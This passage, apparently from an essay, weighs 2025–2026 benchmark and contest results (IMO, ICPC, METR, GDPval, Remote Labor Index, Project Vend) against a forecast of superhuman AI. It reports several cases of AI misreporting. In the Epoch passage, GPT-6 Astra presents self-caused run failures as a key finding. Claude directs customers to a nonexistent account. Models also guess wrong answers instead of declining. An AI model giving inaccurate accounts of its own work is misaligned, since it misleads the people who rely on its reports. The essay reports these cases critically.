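Contests match the forecast's wording more closely because they compare AI with some of the best people at a particular skill. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school pupils six problems over two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. Each problem is worth seven points, and contestants must write full proofs.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), exactly the mark needed for a gold medal. IMO coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs. Three former IMO medallists independently graded OpenAI's proofs and agreed on the marks, but this is a weaker check because OpenAI chose the graders. Both systems solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, which was about covering a 2025 by 2025 grid with rectangular tiles so that every row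 and column has exactly one bare square.

In July 2025, 26 teenagers scored higher than both systems on the same paper. The gap was only one problem, and the systems outscored most of the world's best young mathematicians, but the forecast was that AI would be smarter than any human. Professional mathematicians can't enter the contest, so it doesn't compare AI with the best adults.

Publicly available models did much worse. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, had each model make 32 attempts at a solution and pick its best. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with about 13 points out of 42, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. Grok 4 got about 5, within weeks of Musk's claim that it beat almost all graduate students in every discipline. Many of its answers gave a result with hardly any proof. Grok 4's high marks elsewhere came largely from questions with short final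 answers, but the IMO gives few points for a correct answer without an argument.

### Two programming finals

AI's clearest win of the year came in September at the world final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Each team has three students who share one computer for five hours, so beating the best team is stronger evidence than beating one person. However, OpenAI's system, unlike the students, could work on many problems at once.

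Two months earlier, Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who used to work at OpenAI, had won a different kind of final, with an OpenAI system in second place. AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, had invited 12 leading programmers and the system to its heuristic final in Tokyo. The contestants had ten hours to plan the movements of robots on a grid. Nobody knew the best possible solution, so the most efficient one found won.

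ICPC programs have to be correct and fast enough, while contestants in the AtCoder final spend hours trying ideas and improving on them. Dębiak's win over AI in that final is enough to show that AI failed the every-task test in July. His lead may not have lasted until the deadline, because in December an agent built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI won a shorter AtCoder heuristic contest against about 800 people.

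### Whether unreleased systems count

OpenAI's Olympiad model was experimental and the public could not use it, but that should not rule it out. Musk forecast that AI smarter than any human would exist, and he didn't say that anyone would be able to buy it. A system running in a laboratory on 31 December 2025 counts if somebody has shown what it could do.

Outsiders see only the results a company chooses to publish for an unreleased model, and these may be only its best, whereas a public model has thousands of users looking for its weaknesses. An Olympiad score from an unreleased model is good evidence of its ability in mathematics but almost no evidence of whether it could write a legal brief without inventing cases.

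Whether unreleased systems count makes little difference to the forecast, because even they scored below 26 teenagers. The gap between laboratory and public models had also narrowed by the end of the year. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which was already on sale, had produced 11 of its 12 ICPC solutions. In December Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think to subscribers, and Doshi said it built on the versions that had reached gold standard at the IMO and the ICPC.

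### What changed in 2026

Scores on HLE kept rising after the deadline. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported 48.4% without tools for a version released in February 2026, and by October Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis rankings with 61.4%. That score exceeds Thompson's 50% threshold, but it came ten months too late.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI had achieved perfect scores on that year's Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). NDTV reported that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. AI had matched the best contestants, but the exam could not measure whether it was better because no higher score was possible.

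Later proofs answered that question for much of mathematics. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, proved blowup with no outside force, a result Terence Tao (2026) described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. The Riemann hypothesis was also proved with AI that month. It concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

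These proofs matter mainly for the every-task test, because mathematical research is no longer an easy place to find people who do better than AI. They add little under the breadth test, because they all belong to one subject and AI was already ahead on breadth in academic questions.

They came too late to change the result for 2025. Scores from December 2025 make it unlikely that the models of that month already had the ability but had not yet been run in large enough numbers. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, OpenAI reported 14.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, even with Python and maximum reasoning effort. The example of new mathematics that OpenAI chose to announce with the model was a proof in "a narrow, well-specified setting" of statistical learning theory, and human researchers had to verify it.

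## Checking reliability and independent work in 2025

A model spends only a few minutes on an exam question, and a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next. In most paid work, each step builds on earlier ones, so a single mistake can ruin the result. An AI can therefore do very well on exams but badly on long projects, and measurements from 2025 clearly show this pattern.

### How errors compound

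Suppose an AI gets 99% of its steps right. On an exam of 100 separate questions it scores about 99%. On a task of 100 steps, where any uncorrected mistake spoils the result, it has to get every step right. If the errors are independent, its chance of success is:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The chance falls to half after 69 steps. To finish nine out of ten such tasks, the AI would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

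If the AI notices and repairs half of its mistakes in time, its chance of finishing rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is about 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes. But some mistakes are permanent, such as a payment to the wrong account, and others are hard to notice. The AI can tell that something is wrong when a program crashes, but a floor plan with a missing door opens like any other file.

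### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. It paid skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and timed them. It runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and that an agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

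GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The longest that METR had published by the deadline was about 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which means the model had an even chance of completing a task that takes a professional that long. Its 80% horizon was only about 27 minutes, so it failed about one in five tasks of that length. The 50% estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% range from under two hours to more than twenty. *How to game the METR plot* criticises the method because solving one more task can shift a model's estimate. METR added GPT-5.2 in February 2026, with a 50% horizon of about six hours.

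The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for such curves. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom, and the 80% horizon should be about a third as long:

ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

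The measured gap between 50% and 80% horizons is wider than a constant risk of failure would produce. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was more than ten. In 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of constant risk and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Other fitted curves suggest that the risk falls even faster for people, as one would expect if people recover better from their mistakes.

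*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out a flaw in this reasoning. The same curve would appear if the risk stayed constant within each task but some tasks were much harder than others. Running an agent on the same task several times is more informative, and METR did this with GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures had been random slips, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results. Most of its failures came from tasks it couldn't do at all, at least with the tools it had.

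METR's numbers don't measure how often people succeed, because METR based most task lengths only on successful human attempts. They also don't cover most kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar growth but very different task lengths. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR's tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

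### Two tests of paid work

Two studies from October 2025 compared AI with professionals on real work and got very different results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, used tasks that people with an average of 14 years' experience had created from their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, beat or tied with the expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

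For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers and gave AI agents the original briefs and files. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reached 2.1%, and GPT-5 reached 1.7%. At the prices the freelancers had charged, Manus's successful projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991.

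| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 220 in the set that experts graded | 240 |
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets and slides | Design, video, audio, architecture and games |
| Standard | As good as an expert's work | As good as a freelancer's work, and acceptable to a client |
| Best result in the 2025 study | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The pass marks are too similar to explain much of the gap, and the kind of work explains more. Models are good at producing text and simple code, which make up much of office work but little of what the freelancers sold. GDPval's tasks are also shorter, and models' win rates on it fell steadily as tasks got longer. Both tests supplied the information needed for the job, but GDPval's prompts often also explained where to find data or how to approach the problem. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the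 prompts to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed.

Tasks also differ in how an agent has to check its work. It can reread a report, but it has to play a game and look at a building from several sides. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that couldn't verify their work and fix it. About 46% of the AI submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted or unusable files, and some had more than one of these faults. Typical failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

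The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts. An AI that can both separate a singer's voice from the backing music and write a report has unusual range, which matters for the breadth test. A single freelancer would also do badly on the Remote Labor Index, because it covers 23 categories of work. If the projects were spread evenly, an architect who could do only one category would complete about 4% of them, not far above Manus's 2.5%. Under the breadth test, Manus's score is therefore weaker evidence against the forecast than it looks. Still, the architect could probably manage simple jobs in several other categories, and would notice that an eight-second video was too short.

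The Remote Labor Index is close to decisive evidence against the forecast under the every-task test. People had completed every project in the study, and AI failed to match their work on more than 97% of them. The study came out before Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but closing such a gap in two months would have taken extraordinary progress.

GDPval gives the forecast much better support. In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons with professionals' work. That suggests AI was at least as good as an experienced professional at most well-defined office tasks. But OpenAI made both the benchmark and the model, and beating one expert doesn't show that a model can beat the best. Win rates also count a loss the same whether it came from a catastrophic mistake or dull writing. When professionals looked again at the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they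 most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

### Novel puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 tests whether an AI can work out a rule it hasn't met before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need almost no knowledge, so a model can't rely on what it has memorised.

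In July 2025 xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, nearly double Claude Opus 4's 8.6%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had given the puzzles to more than 400 people, who averaged about 60%. At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. By December GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54.2%, close to the human average. AI had closed most of the gap to that average in five months, but to fulfil Musk's forecast it would also have had to beat the best solvers.

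### A simulated shop and a real one

Vending-Bench is a simulation in which an AI runs a vending machine business over many months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is easy, so the benchmark mainly measures whether an AI can keep making sensible decisions for a long time. Grok 4 finished with an average of $4,694 over five runs and sold 4,569 items, while the human comparison finished with $844 and sold 344.

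Grok 4 beat the human score on this test of long, independent work, but the comparison is weak. The human score came from a single attempt by one person, who wasn't chosen for skill at running shops. The result therefore doesn't show that Grok 4 could beat every human at this task.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic ran a real version of the Vending-Bench simulation, called Project Vend. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, and people from Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, did the physical work. The shop lost money, even though the same model had beaten the human score in the simulation. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

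Real customers probably explain much of this difference. They haggled, joked and asked for odd things, and Claude was too eager to please them. Simulated customers only decide whether to buy at the listed price. Project Vend doesn't show how Grok 4 would have done, because it used an older model from another company. By December, newer Claude models with better tools had largely stopped the losses, though people could still trick them into bad deals. An ordinary shopkeeper would have avoided most of the early mistakes. Musk described a similar weakness in Grok 4 when he said it might at times lack common sense.

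### False answers

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis published results from a test of 6,000 factual questions that let models decline to answer. Grok 4 answered about 40% correctly. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer about 64% of the time instead of declining. Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% correctly but gave a wrong answer to about 88% of the rest. Each model therefore gave wrong answers to about 40% of all the questions.

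These were hard questions, so the rate in everyday use would be much lower. Their difficulty excuses low accuracy but not such frequent guessing, which is consistent with GPT-5's calibration error of 50% on Humanity's Last Exam. Guessing also makes long tasks harder. If an agent invents a figure in step three and doesn't flag it as a guess, it has no reason to recheck that figure when step forty comes out wrong.

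### Whether unreliability is a lack of intelligence

Someone defending the forecast could argue that these results measure reliability rather than intelligence, since brilliant people also make careless mistakes in arithmetic. A corrupted file may reflect the software an AI was using more than the AI's intelligence, and the same model might do much better with better tools.

Some evidence supports the claim that tools limited the models' scores. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects when it worked through typed commands, but 0.8% when it had to operate a computer by screen and mouse. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a longer prompt that told GPT-5 to inspect its files before submitting them. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The 2025 scores therefore understate what the models could do. But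 these gains are small compared with the gap on freelance work, and nobody had shown by the deadline that better tools would close it.

The prompt experiment also counts against the objection. GPT-5 could always inspect its files but mostly didn't until someone told it to. Knowing when to check, and what a mistake would look like, is part of what people mean by being good at intellectual work. And carelessness can't explain the tasks that GPT-5 failed in every one of METR's runs.

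People also make mistakes, but the most careful person at each task notices and fixes more of them, and the forecast required AI to outdo even that person. The objection that people make mistakes too is stronger under the breadth test, where an AI's knowledge and speed could make up for weak checking. But an average that left out finishing long jobs would still be hard to defend.

### What changed in 2026

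The simplest weaknesses shrank quickly. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, and quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying the model had in effect reached human parity on it. In November, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote that the remaining gaps were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, meaning that it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer.

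Judgement improved more slowly. The research group Epoch AI has tested AI's judgement on its own work, using the standards it applies to its staff. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to hand his tasks over to AI, which failed all of them. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got about as much background as a new employee and had one attempt with no help.

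Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65% of the test's requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. It failed to recognise its own mistake, the same weakness seen in 2025, though it is a much more capable system. However, Epoch dropped one chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

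*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described a harder test of independent research, in which models had to invent a training technique as useful as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of that paper's improvement. The best human players also kept their lead in at least one video game, the strategy game Slay the Spire. At its hardest setting, top players win an estimated 85% of runs, while the best model won 20%.

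Epoch repeated its workplace test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, though Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.
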